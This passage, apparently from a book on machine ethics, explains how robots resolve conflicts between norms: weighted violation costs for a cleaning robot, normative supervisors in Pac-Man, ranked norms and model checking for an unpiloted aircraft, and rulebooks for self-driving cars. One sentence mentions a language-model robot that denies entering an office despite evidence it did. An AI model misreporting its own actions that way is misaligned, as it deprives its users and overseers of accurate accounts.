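Checking a robot's rules in advance can reveal a conflict, but a robot that runs into one at work still has to do something. Scheutz argued that such a robot needs a way to compare violations, and he doubted that suitable numbers would be available when it needed them. He later helped design a planner whose users supply the numbers beforehand. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, tested it on a simulated vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a person. The robot has four norms, each with a weight for how much it matters:

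| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean. | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking. | 5 |
| Do not get damaged. | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured. | 40,000 |

The planner uses these weights to calculate a violation cost, which measures how badly a course of action breaks the norms, and looks for the course with the lowest violation cost.

### Why maximising the chance of full obedience fails

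The planner represents the robot's surroundings as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states (such as "robot in Room 1, battery at 8, puddle on the floor"), the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. For example, vacuuming for one time step uses two units of battery, and the person moves to the other room with a probability of 0.125 at each step. A policy specifies what the robot does in every situation. Most models of this kind also award points for useful results, but this one uses norms instead.

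Each norm is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and U means "until". The cleaning norm is G roomsClean, and the damage norm is G ¬robotDamaged. The norm against interrupting contains the formula ¬talk U ¬talking, which means the robot does not talk until the person has stopped talking. Software turns each formula into an automaton, a small program that reads what is true at each step and tracks whether the robot is satisfying the norm.

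Earlier planners used such automata to find the policy with the highest probability of satisfying a formula. This method does not work for the cleaning robot because the person makes a mess in one step out of five on average, so the rooms will not always be clean whatever the robot does. A robot that vacuums all day and one that never moves both have zero probability of fully obeying the cleaning norm. A planner that only maximises this probability therefore cannot rank the first robot above the second.

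### Suspending a norm at a price

Kasenberg and Scheutz give the robot an extra choice. At each step, besides picking an ordinary action, it either keeps or suspends each norm. If it keeps a norm, the automaton reads the step as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton skips the step as though it had not happened, and the robot pays the norm's weight. The violation cost of a whole course of action is

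Viol = Σ γᵗWₜ, for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Wₜ is the total weight of the norms that the robot suspends at step t. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later violations count for less. In the tests it was 0.99, so suspending the cleaning norm for three steps gives a discounted total of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. Before the robot starts, the planner computes which actions have the lowest expected discounted total. The robot never has to infer that it ought to do two incompatible things, so normative explosion does not arise.

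At each step, the robot also reviews its history and revises its choice of when each norm was kept or suspended, selecting the explanation with the lowest penalty. Without this, a single unexpected crumb would permanently violate "always keep the rooms clean", and the robot would have no further reason to clean.

### Four situations

In the first test, the robot has only the cleaning norm. Its battery holds ten units, enough for at most five steps of vacuuming, and if the battery runs flat, the robot can never clean again. It therefore vacuums for as long as it can, then docks to recharge while the floor gets dirty. The single norm conflicts with itself, because cleaning now would prevent cleaning later.

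In the second, vacuuming up a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle will evaporate in three steps, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot goes and cleans that.

In the third case, there is broken glass on the floor of Room 1. Vacuuming it up would damage the robot, but the glass injures the person each time they walk in, and the robot cannot warn anyone. Leaving the glass for even one step has an expected cost of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

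In the fourth, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone in the other room. It needs one step to get there, and the call will still be going on with a probability of 0.8. Somebody who knows about the glass can avoid it, so the robot can then leave it on the floor permanently. The cost is

0.8 × 0.99 × 5 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

The first part is the expected penalty for interrupting, and the second is the penalty for leaving the room dirty forever. Since the penalty for damage would be 200, the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass where it is.

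| Situation | Robot's choice | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | Wait | 2.9701 | Vacuum it up | 200 |
| Glass, no warning possible | Vacuum it up | 200 | Leave it for one step | At least 5,001 |
| Glass, person on the phone | Warn and leave it | 103.96 | Vacuum it up | 200 |

Most owners would probably accept the first three choices. They would also accept the interruption in the fourth, because preventing an injury justifies it. Leaving broken glass on the floor forever is stranger, and it accounts for 100 of the 103.96.

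### What the discount factor decides

Suppose the discount factor is 0.995 instead of 0.99. The cost of warning the person and leaving the glass becomes

0.8 × 0.995 × 5 + 1/(1 − 0.995) = 3.98 + 200 = 203.98

Vacuuming up the glass still carries a penalty of 200, so the robot now does that and damages itself. Its choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.9949. Nothing morally relevant has changed, because the glass, the call and the person are the same.

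The length of a time step matters in the same way. Suppose an engineer halves the time step and raises the discount factor to about 0.995, so that a violation a minute away counts as much as before. The robot is now penalized for the dirty room twice as often, and the total penalty for leaving it dirty permanently rises to about 200. If the damage still counts only once, the robot vacuums up the glass unless the engineer also halves the weight of the cleaning norm.

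Discounting also reduces the weight of distant harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, an injury that is certain to happen 528 steps from now has a weight of about 198, less than that of immediate damage to the robot. If each step lasts one second, the injury is less than nine minutes away. A robot that could prevent it only by damaging itself now would let it happen.

Kasenberg and Scheutz use a discount factor because an endless series of violations would otherwise have an infinite cost, and they call its moral validity debatable. They mention two alternatives, but neither solves the problem. One adds up undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps. Warning the person and leaving the glass for n steps would then cost 4 + n, so the robot would interrupt the call if its plan covered 195 steps and damage itself if it covered 197. The other minimises the average cost per step over unlimited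 time, so any single violation, even an injury, would add nothing to the average.

A better solution is to give the robot another option. In the simulation only the robot can clean, but in a real home it could ask the person to sweep up the glass. If that took ten steps, the penalty for warning the person would be about 13.5 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 13.8 with 0.995, so the robot would make the same choice either way. Planning ahead could also remove the interruption, since a robot with a screen could silently show the person a written warning during the call.

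### Where the weights come from

Somebody has to choose the weights, and Kasenberg and Scheutz do not derive theirs from anything. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so one way to judge them is to state those ratios. With their weights, damage to the robot is as bad as 40 interrupted conversations, and an injury to a person is as bad as damage to 200 robots. The robot would therefore accept up to a 0.5% risk of injuring somebody to save itself from damage. An owner may well have an opinion about that risk even if they have none about a weight of 40,000.

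The four situations do not test the weights very hard, because any weight for damage between 104 and 5,000 would lead to the same choices. If the weight had been 1,000 instead of 200, the change of discount factor would not have altered the choice in the phone case. Before selling a robot, a manufacturer could vary each number and see which decisions change. If a small adjustment changes a decision, a person should decide what the robot ought to do in that case.

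Adding up weighted violations also means many small breaches can outweigh a large one. This is sometimes reasonable, since an owner might prefer one repair bill to a thousand interrupted calls, but it is harder to accept when the large breach is an injury. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot's weights happen to prevent the worst trade-offs. No norm can add more than 100 times its weight to the total, so breaking the three lesser norms at every step forever adds 100 + 500 + 20,000 = 20,600, about half as much as one immediate injury. But with a discount factor of 0.99999, a permanently dirty room adds 100,000, more than two injuries. Kasenberg and Scheutz say future work could use a strict ranking instead, which would rule out such trades.

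The planner also handles long lists of norms poorly. Each additional norm doubles the number of ways to keep or suspend them, and the norm's automaton multiplies the number of states. Four norms give 16 combinations at each step, while the 63 rules in one of the language-model robots described earlier would give more than nine quintillion. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest considering only the norms likely to matter in a given situation, but somebody then has to predict which ones those are. The planner also needs the probability of every outcome, which robots rarely have outside a simulation.

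Finally, none of the four norms covers what the robot should do after violating one. A designer could add a contrary-to-duty rule, such as "if you have interrupted a call, apologise when it ends", but this fifth norm would double the number of combinations again.

### A robot that explains which rule it broke

Because the norms are explicit formulas, a program can work out which ones the robot broke and why. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this with a simulated shopping robot. Its user wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. One rule requires it to leave the shop with everything the user wants, and another forbids it to leave with anything it has not paid for.

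In this version, each rule has a priority as well as a weight. The robot uses weights to trade off rules of equal priority, but it never breaks a higher-priority rule for the sake of lower-priority ones. The rule against stealing has the higher priority, so the robot buys the glasses and goes home without the watch. How bad it is to break a rule depends on the number of objects involved, so stealing two things is worse than stealing one.

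When the user asks the robot why it acted as it did, the program works through several checks:

1. It checks whether the question is based on a mistake. If the user asks why the robot bought nothing, the robot replies that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether the robot could have done otherwise. If the user asks why it did not buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.
3. If there was an alternative, the program constructs it and compares the violation costs. The robot could have left with both items by stealing one, and it replies that this would have broken more important rules. On request, it describes the theft step by step and names the rule.
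4. If the alternative was equally good, the robot admits it. Buying the watch instead of the glasses would have been no worse.

Kasenberg and colleagues asked people to compare these answers with those of simpler versions. The full version did better on the robot's intelligibility, people's understanding of it, and their trust that it would follow norms. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019) describes a companion system that also lets users tell the robot to add or remove a norm, or ask what it would do under a different set of norms. An owner could therefore find out what a new rule would change before adopting it.

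The program derives these explanations from the same rules and costs that determined what the robot did. This makes them more trustworthy than the account of a language-model robot, which may deny having entered an office despite having information that it did. But they don't explain the ranking itself, so the robot can tell its user that stealing is worse than coming home without the watch, but not why. Few users would ask why stealing is worse, but in the phone case with a discount factor of 0.995, an accurate explanation would be that vacuuming had a cost of 200 and leaving the glass had a cost of 203.98. This explains the decision without justifying it, and an owner with a damaged robot might reasonably want a better reason.

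The program also treats the result of every action as certain, so it could not yet explain a choice that depended on an 80% chance that someone was still on the phone. The shopping robot's user could have avoided the conflict by checking the prices or saying which item mattered more.

### Filtering out forbidden actions

Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and their colleagues in Vienna began with a method that needs no weights. It works with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as many points as possible. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding two ghosts. After eating a power pellet, the player can eat the ghosts for a while, earning 200 points for each. The team added a "vegan" norm that forbids eating ghosts.

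Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attached a supervisor to a player that had already learned the game. Before each move, the supervisor does the following:

1. It translates the positions of the player and the ghosts into logical facts, and the norms into rules that other rules can defeat.
2. A theorem prover, which is a program that draws logical conclusions, works out which moves the norms forbid. To be cautious, it counts any move that might result in eating a ghost.
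3. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the player picks the best of the others.
4. If the norms forbid every move, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It gives each move a score, the number of rules that the move applies minus the number that it defeats, and lets the player choose among the moves with the highest score.

The last step resembles a principle of the seventh-century Indian philosopher Kumārila, who discussed conflicts between commands in the Vedas. The principle is to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

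The vegan player sometimes has no permitted move. If it is in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side, it may eat one by moving either way, and it may also eat one by standing still, since the ghosts move too. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, proved that this can happen in only one other situation, when a single ghost blocks the way out of a dead end. They also ran 1,000 games under each of several sets of rules:

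| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 1.74 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.043 |
| Vegan, and keep off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0 |
| Vegan, and keep out of the areas around them | 0% | −175.0 | 0 |

With the vegan norm, the player scored fewer points but won almost as many games. The same kind of player ate no ghosts in an earlier test of 100 games but about 43 in the longer test, so a short trial can easily miss a rare conflict.

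The player could avoid these conflicts by planning ahead. Ghosts are only edible after the player eats a power pellet, and the player can win without eating any. But when the team banned the power pellets, the player lost most of its games. It had learned to play without this rule, so it kept choosing to move towards a pellet, and the supervisor kept removing that move. Sometimes the next best choice was to stand still, and the player could then stay stuck until a ghost caught it. The ban also created dead ends where ghosts could trap the player. The other rule blocked access to food that the player needed to win. A filter that checks one move at a time cannot plan a route around a conflict, but Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner can if it has an accurate model of the world.

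The team also tested what should happen after a violation. In one version, a player that had eaten one ghost was free to eat more. It broke the vegan norm 55 times in 1,000 games but ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra points influenced the player's learning and led it into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. Another version had a contrary-to-duty rule: if the player does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. When no move was permitted, the supervisor then recommended only standing still. The contrary-to-duty rule seems safer, because it limits what the player may do after a violation instead of rewarding the violation.

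Counting rules avoids the problem of choosing weights, but it treats all rules as equally important. Suppose the cleaning robot simply counted the norms that each option might break in the phone case:

| Option | Norms it might break | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum up the glass | Damage | 1 |
| Warn the person and leave the glass | Interrupting, cleaning | 2 |
| Do nothing | Injury, cleaning | 2 |

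The robot would damage itself. If it could not vacuum, it would have no reason to prefer warning the person to letting them walk onto the glass. The supervisor's logic lets a designer prevent this by stating that one rule defeats another. For example, the rule against interrupting could have an exception for danger, so that warning the person would break only the cleaning norm. The weighted planner, in contrast, counts the interruption as a violation of weight 5 however good the reason for it. The exception seems closer to how people think about interruptions, since few would expect an apology from someone who had just saved them from injury.

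The calculus of Olson and colleagues also does without weights, by letting the more recent norm prevail. If somebody asks for help with Monday's cooking and later rules out any help before noon, the robot follows the later instruction on Monday morning. This keeps the robot up to date with what people want, but it would work poorly in the phone case, where the order of the two instructions has nothing to do with the danger.

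### Teaching the norms during training

A player that learns the norms along with the game can take them into account when planning. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, therefore used the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the player. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, pointed out that this version could not identify the most compliant action when every available action broke some norm. The 2024 version counts the violations. It also computes the theorem prover's verdicts in advance, which makes training much faster.

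*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) returns to a numerical approach. It adapts the "restraining bolt", a training method named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The original method gives a program extra points for satisfying a temporal-logic formula. The adapted version uses formulas that describe violations and takes points away for each one. This matters because a program that earns points for compliance can collect more by dragging out its task.

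Researchers at first set the size of each penalty by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) introduced an algorithm that calculates the penalties from a strict ranking of the norms. This partly answers where the weights come from, because people may find it easier to agree on a ranking than on numbers. But the calculation needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for just two norms.

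Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, also give a moral reason against a strict ranking. If avoiding collisions always came first, a self-driving car would never leave the garage, since every journey carries some risk. They therefore let a large improvement on a lesser norm outweigh a slight worsening on a more important one. The designer writes a formula that rates a player's overall results. In their formula, compliance with a norm counts ten times as much as compliance with a norm one rank below. The computer then trains players with each of 100 combinations of penalties and keeps the combination with the best rating. The designer still has to choose a weight, but it now applies to observable results, such as how often the player breaks each norm.

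The new players use neural networks, which can handle far more situations than the tables in earlier versions. Under the vegan norm, they ate fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game. Two rival methods from 2025 averaged 0.06 and 0.19, and both need an abstract model of the game, which the new method does not.

Neufeld and colleagues also created a direct conflict by adding a "hungry" norm, which requires the player to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. A player that reaches 100 points has to break at least one of the two norms. The hungry norm ranked higher, so the best result was to eat exactly one ghost. The team trained players with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, using the same penalties for both:

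| Player | Games in which it broke the hungry norm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no norms | 73% | 3.64 | 85% |
| PPO, both norms | 4% | 1.03 | 82% |
| DQN, both norms | 41% | 0.09 | 18% |

The PPO player came close to the smallest possible violation. When the team added a contrary-to-duty rule requiring it to miss a turn after eating a ghost, the player obeyed almost every time and won 90% of its games.

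The DQN player broke neither norm in about half of its games, but only by losing before it reached 100 points. Since both players had the same penalties, a designer cannot tell from the penalties alone how a robot will handle a conflict, and has to test the trained robot in situations where the norms clash.

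## An unpiloted aircraft: safety against the mission and the rules of the air

People assume that a pilot will break the Rules of the Air, aviation's traffic law, if that is the only way to save a life. An unpiloted aircraft will do so only if somebody has programmed it to, and the authority that certifies the aircraft will want evidence of how it chooses. Webster, Fisher and colleagues checked a model of an aircraft's control system against some of the British rules in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues then studied emergencies in which every option breaks some norm, first in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* and later in a longer article, *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016). Their aircraft uses a strict ranking of norms instead of the cleaning robot's weights, and they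 set out to prove that it follows the ranking.

### Breaking a norm only as a last resort

A type of program called a BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent makes the aircraft's high-level decisions. Its beliefs are its information about the aircraft and the surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its goals. A programmer supplies plans, which determine what the agent does to reach a goal given its beliefs. For example, if it believes another aircraft is approaching head-on, its plan is to turn right, as the Rules of the Air require.

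Dennis and colleagues assume that these ordinary plans are ethical and that somebody has already verified that they obey the Rules of the Air. When no ordinary plan applies, or the agent has tried one without success, it does the following:

1. It sends its goal, and the norms that matter in the current phase of flight, to a separate planner.
2. The planner returns new plans and labels each with the norms it might violate.
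3. The agent compares the labels, using a ranked list of norms for that phase.
4. It carries out the best plan. If that fails, it moves on to the next best, and it never tries the same plan twice for the same goal.

Each phase needs its own list because moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground but is usually harmless in the air.

Every norm on the list has a rank, and a higher number means a worse violation. Let nᵢ(p) be the number of norms of rank i that plan p might violate. In effect, the agent prefers plan p to plan q if

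nᵢ(p) < nᵢ(q) at the highest rank i where the two numbers differ

So it compares the worst violations first and looks at lesser ones only to break ties. A plan with no violations ranks above every plan that has any.

### Low fuel, worked by hand

In one emergency, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner returns three options:

| Landing site | Norms the plan might violate | Ranks |
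|---|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage critical infrastructure; do not hit objects on the ground; the 500-foot low-flying rule; do not damage own aircraft | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people in it | Do not hit people; the low-flying rule | 5, 2 |
| Empty public road | Do not damage critical infrastructure; the low-flying rule | 4, 2 |

All three plans break the low-flying rule, so some violation is unavoidable. The agent chooses like this:

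1. The worst violations have ranks 4, 5 and 4, so the agent rejects the field with people in it.
2. The other two plans each have one violation of rank 4, which is a tie.
3. At rank 3, the field with power lines has one violation and the road has none. The aircraft lands on the road.

The ranks only put the norms in order, so adding them up would be a mistake. The totals would be 10 for the power lines, 7 for the people and 6 for the road, so the aircraft would still land on the road. But if the road were closed, it would land among the people to avoid the power lines.

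In a second emergency, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. It turns left into the runway lights rather than right towards a member of staff or straight on into a manned aircraft crossing the runway.

In a third scenario, an intruder approaches head-on. The agent turns right, but the intruder stays on a collision course. The agent then turns left, which breaks a rule of the air, but the intruder changes course to match. The two remaining plans, an emergency landing and a return to base, both risk hitting another aircraft. The agent returns to base because the landing would also violate other norms.

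Operators could prevent many such emergencies by requiring a larger fuel reserve, surveying emergency landing sites along the route and inspecting the brakes, though they can do little about an intruder. The ranked lists don't include the obligations that the aircraft or its operator has afterwards. An aircraft that has landed on a public road should at least warn approaching drivers and report its location.

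### What the model checker proved

Dennis and colleagues tested the agent with a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program and checks whether a formula holds in all of them. They used the third emergency and let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so that each plan might succeed or fail. Each formula took less than half a minute to check. One of the four was:

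□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate{φ₃, φ₄})

Here □ means "always from now on" and B means "the agent believes". The norm φ₃ forbids hitting objects on the ground, and φ₄ forbids hitting other aircraft. The formula means that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan might violate φ₃, it also believes that every plan it has not yet tried might violate φ₃ or φ₄.

These four formulas cover the comparison of worst violations but not the tie-break. An agent that made the emergency landing instead of returning to base would satisfy all four, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues point out that similar formulas can establish the rest.

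The checker examines the agent's actual code before the agent is used, so, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes, the checking does not slow the agent down in use. But the proof covers only the agent's choices given its beliefs. In a talk on this research, Fisher described this as verifying "not what system does, but what it tries to do". If the planner overlooks a walker in a field and labels the field as empty, the aircraft may land there without violating any of the formulas. In the experiments, the researchers wrote the plans and labels for each emergency by hand, so this error could not occur.

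The proof does not show that the ranking is right either. The printed program for the brake failure lists the ranks in reverse, so that damaging the unpiloted aircraft is the worst violation and hitting the manned aircraft is the least bad. An agent that applied the comparison rule to this list would continue straight into the manned aircraft. The reversal is probably a misprint, since Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left. But an agent using the reversed list would still pass a check of whether it follows its list.

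Even without misprints, people can disagree about the order. The researchers' general list ranks damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, while their lists for the emergencies rank damage to the aircraft as least serious. This doesn't change the choices above, but under the general list, an aircraft that had to either ditch in a pond or clip a barn would clip the barn.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, therefore distinguish checking that a program follows its ethical rules from checking that the rules are the right ones. For the second task, they suggest testing the rules on scenarios with a known right answer. In the landing case, they added an empty field to the options, ran the checker on every combination of available sites, and confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available.

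They learned the need for this when a smart home they had programmed with the doctrine of double effect would not evacuate people from a fire at night. The doctrine, a principle from Catholic theology, forbids, among other things, using a bad effect as a means to a good one. People's safety scored 10, and having the lights on scored −1 because it uses electricity. People could not find their way out in the dark, so turning on the lights would have been a bad effect used as a means to their safety, which the doctrine forbids. A homeowner who read the rules would probably have approved them, because each looks reasonable on its own.

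### Newer ways to check

Ghosh and Smith's *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025) adapts the aircraft examples to a take-off among as many as 40 obstacles. Their checker took about a tenth of a second per question. Their method deletes forbidden moves from the model and lets the aircraft stay where it is instead. This works if stopping is safe, but an aircraft with failed brakes cannot stop, and the method cannot choose the least bad of several forbidden moves.

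Another approach is to enforce rules while the robot is working. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes a program that monitors a rehabilitation robot and corrects its behaviour according to nine rules, with negligible delay. Staff can add or remove rules without rebuilding the robot, but a proof about the old rules may not hold for the new ones. Dennis and Fisher (2024) suggest that a system whose values change in use could re-check itself against standard scenarios and flag any result that seems contrary to ordinary ethics.

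Agents that learn by trial and error are harder to check, as the Pac-Man players showed. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas propose a logic for comparing what such an agent ought to do with what it does, and for changing its behaviour where the two differ. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) instead gives the agent explicit rules, with an order of priority for obligations it cannot meet together.

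Experiments can find mistakes that a proof about an aircraft's beliefs would miss. *REBAR* (2026) scores a military search drone's behaviour on 135 observable measures derived from five ethical principles. One concern is whether the drone mistakes a bystander for a target, an error that checking its reasoning could not rule out. But an experiment covers only the situations its designers included.

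### Strict ranking compared with weights

With violation costs like the cleaning robot's, many small breaches can outweigh a grave one. A strict ranking never makes such a trade, but it has the opposite fault when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that hitting a person has a cost of 1,000,000, cutting a power line 1,000 and delivering a parcel late 1:

| The aircraft must either … | Choice with weights | Choice with a strict ranking |
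|---|---|---|
| hit one person for certain, or deliver two million parcels late | Hit the person (1,000,000 against 2,000,000) | Deliver the parcels late |
| run a one-in-a-million risk of hitting a person, or cut a power line for certain | Run the risk (1 against 1,000) | Cut the power line |

Most people would reject the weighted choice in the first row and the ranked choice in the second, particularly if the power line supplied a hospital. The ranking fails because the labels record only that a plan might violate a norm, so the agent treats a remote risk of violation the same as a certain one.

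Adding probabilities to the labels does not solve this. If the agent compares plans first by their risk of hitting someone, it will choose a risk of 1.0 in a million over 1.1 in a million, whatever else the chosen plan destroys. The lower norms would decide only exact ties, which are rare. Huemer argued in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) that strict priorities tend to make lesser considerations irrelevant, demand absurd sacrifices or produce paradoxes.

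The usual fix is to set a threshold. The aircraft might ignore any risk below 1 in 100,000 of hitting a person. It would then accept the one-in-a-million risk to spare the power line, but it would still never hit someone to save parcels.

The threshold also creates a paradox, because whether a flight is acceptable depends on how flights are grouped. Suppose that each of two flights carries a risk of 0.6 in 100,000. Each is acceptable alone, but a planner that treats them as a single plan would reject it because the combined risk is 1.2 in 100,000. An operator that makes 100,000 such flights has about a 45% chance of hitting at least one person, although every flight passed the test. The operator could instead set an annual limit for the whole fleet, but then a flight that was acceptable in January might be forbidden in December because earlier flights had used up the allowance.

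The sudden jump at the threshold is also hard to defend. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that if some benefit outweighs a small risk, a larger benefit should seemingly outweigh a larger risk. If saving one power line justifies a risk of 0.9 in 100,000, saving ten should justify a risk of 1.1 in 100,000. Anyone who accepts this reasoning at every step ends up using weights again.

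Philosophers disagree about whether strict priorities can survive these objections. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) defends them with expected utility theory, the standard theory for weighing outcomes by their probability. But Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that such models permit a person to choose in circles, leave them paralysed, or give extreme importance to the smallest difference in value. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove more generally that any theory of uncertain prospects that rules out circular preferences must either gamble enormous gains at terrible odds or give up enormous gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A ranking with a threshold for the whole fleet is still a reasonable choice for an aircraft, because regulators can see the threshold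 and argue about it.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that picks the policy least likely to give reason for regret. An outcome gives reason to regret a policy only if another policy would have turned out better and could have been expected to. A reasonable risk that ends badly therefore does not count against the choice.

The test case is a diabetic called Hal, who has lost his insulin and could take some from a neighbour without permission. In the simple version, Hal has an 84% chance of dying if he waits and a 25% chance if he takes the insulin, but taking it puts the neighbour at the same 25% risk. The people who approve the system have to choose how to rank a rule against any chance of theft. If they rank it first, Hal has to wait. If they rank it equally with concern for the two lives, the planner weighs the regrets under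 both.

### When giving up the mission is itself a violation

The aircraft's mission is one of its goals but is not in its ranked lists, so it violates nothing by turning back. This is fine when the mission is to photograph a coastline, but not when the aircraft is carrying blood to someone who will die without it.

The 2016 definition of a principle could cover the patient, because it forbids the agent both to cause a bad outcome and to allow one. But *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes the case study as labelling plans only for collisions and breaches of the Rules of the Air. A plan to return to base with the blood would carry no label, so the agent would prefer it to a plan that broke even the most minor rule. The planner should therefore also label a plan with the harm it would do to people who depend on the mission. While a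 late parcel calls for an apology or a refund, the danger to a patient whose blood is late should have the same rank as danger to people on the ground.

A ranking cannot settle a conflict between two dangers of the same rank. Scheutz's military transport robot faces such a conflict when missing soldiers call it to rescue them from behind enemy lines while it is carrying wounded people. Even a detour to find out how strong the enemy is would endanger the wounded.

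An example with invented numbers illustrates what the detour might be worth. Suppose there are three passengers, and four missing soldiers will die without help. The enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong. If it is weak, a rescue attempt would save all four soldiers. If it is strong, an attempt would kill the passengers and save nobody. The detour itself gives each passenger a 10% chance of dying.

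| Option | Average lives gained, compared with driving on |
|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 |
| Attempt the rescue without scouting | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 |
| Scout, then attempt the rescue only if the enemy is weak | 0.5 × 4 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.7 |

Scouting scores highest, but the calculation leaves out what the robot's operators owe the passengers, who boarded believing it would take them to a hospital. The passengers might agree to the detour if asked. If the robot can reach a commander, the commander should decide, since no designer could have settled the question in advance by choosing the right numbers. If the robot drives on, it should tell the soldiers it is not coming, so that they do not wait, and pass their position to someone who can help.

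A designer may also worry that a robot will never finish its work because there is always something more ethical to do. Kolker and colleagues mention an investment system that could donate to charity until its owner went bankrupt. They give the planner a budget, which limits how much it may use on average before reaching its goal, and the planner discards any policy that would exceed it. A delivery drone's budget might be twenty minutes of flying time. If helping an injured walker would take thirty, the planner would discard the only policy that helps her. The budget in effect ranks the mission above her safety, so it should not apply to emergencies.

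A drone's rules can include exceptions that give its mission more or less weight depending on the circumstances. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) models a drone that looks for fires at a warehouse and sprays water on them until the fire brigade arrives. The paper's tools check the rules for conflicts and then check whether a model of the drone obeys them. Under one rule, the drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts recording. If a person is nearby, it must go home instead, because a loud alarm would disturb them. But if the air is hotter than 35 °C, it may stay and film without restriction, because the heat suggests a fire, which matters more than a bystander's privacy.

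The drone therefore abandons its mission to spare a bystander only when it believes there is no fire. It judges this crudely, by the temperature of the air. It could film people freely on a hot afternoon with no fire in sight, and it might fly away from a small fire on a cold morning. A model checker could prove that the drone obeys the rule in both cases. The thermal camera it already carries would be a better guide than air temperature. Software that blurred faces before sending the video would let the drone protect bystanders' privacy without leaving.

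## Self-driving cars that rank traffic rules

The fire drone has few enough rules that its designers can write in each exception. A self-driving car has far more, and many of them can conflict. For example, a car may cross a solid line to avoid a crash but not to save time. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking the rules instead of listing the exceptions. They worked at nuTonomy, whose self-driving cars then used about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, down to "do not scare farm animals".

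### How a rulebook compares trajectories

The car's planning software compares many possible trajectories. Each trajectory includes the movements of everyone on the scene, not just the car's. A rule is a function that gives each trajectory a violation score. A score of 0 means the trajectory follows the rule, and a higher score means a worse violation. A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking, which may be partial. One rule can outrank another, two rules can have equal rank, or the rulebook can leave two rules unranked relative to each other.

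Let r(x) be the score of trajectory x on rule r, and let r′ > r mean that rule r′ has higher priority than rule r. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

In words, x may break a rule more badly than y only if x does better than y on some more important rule. If the rulebook ranks all its rules in a single order of importance, this is a strict ranking like the aircraft's, except that it compares how badly each option breaks a norm instead of counting the norms it might break.

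A planner that simply forbids collisions cannot choose a trajectory when every one ends in a collision. Scheutz found the same problem with lists of forbidden actions. Censi and colleagues therefore treat no outcome as infeasible. They score every trajectory, however terrible, so the car always has a least bad option.

### Scoring a rule that the car has to break

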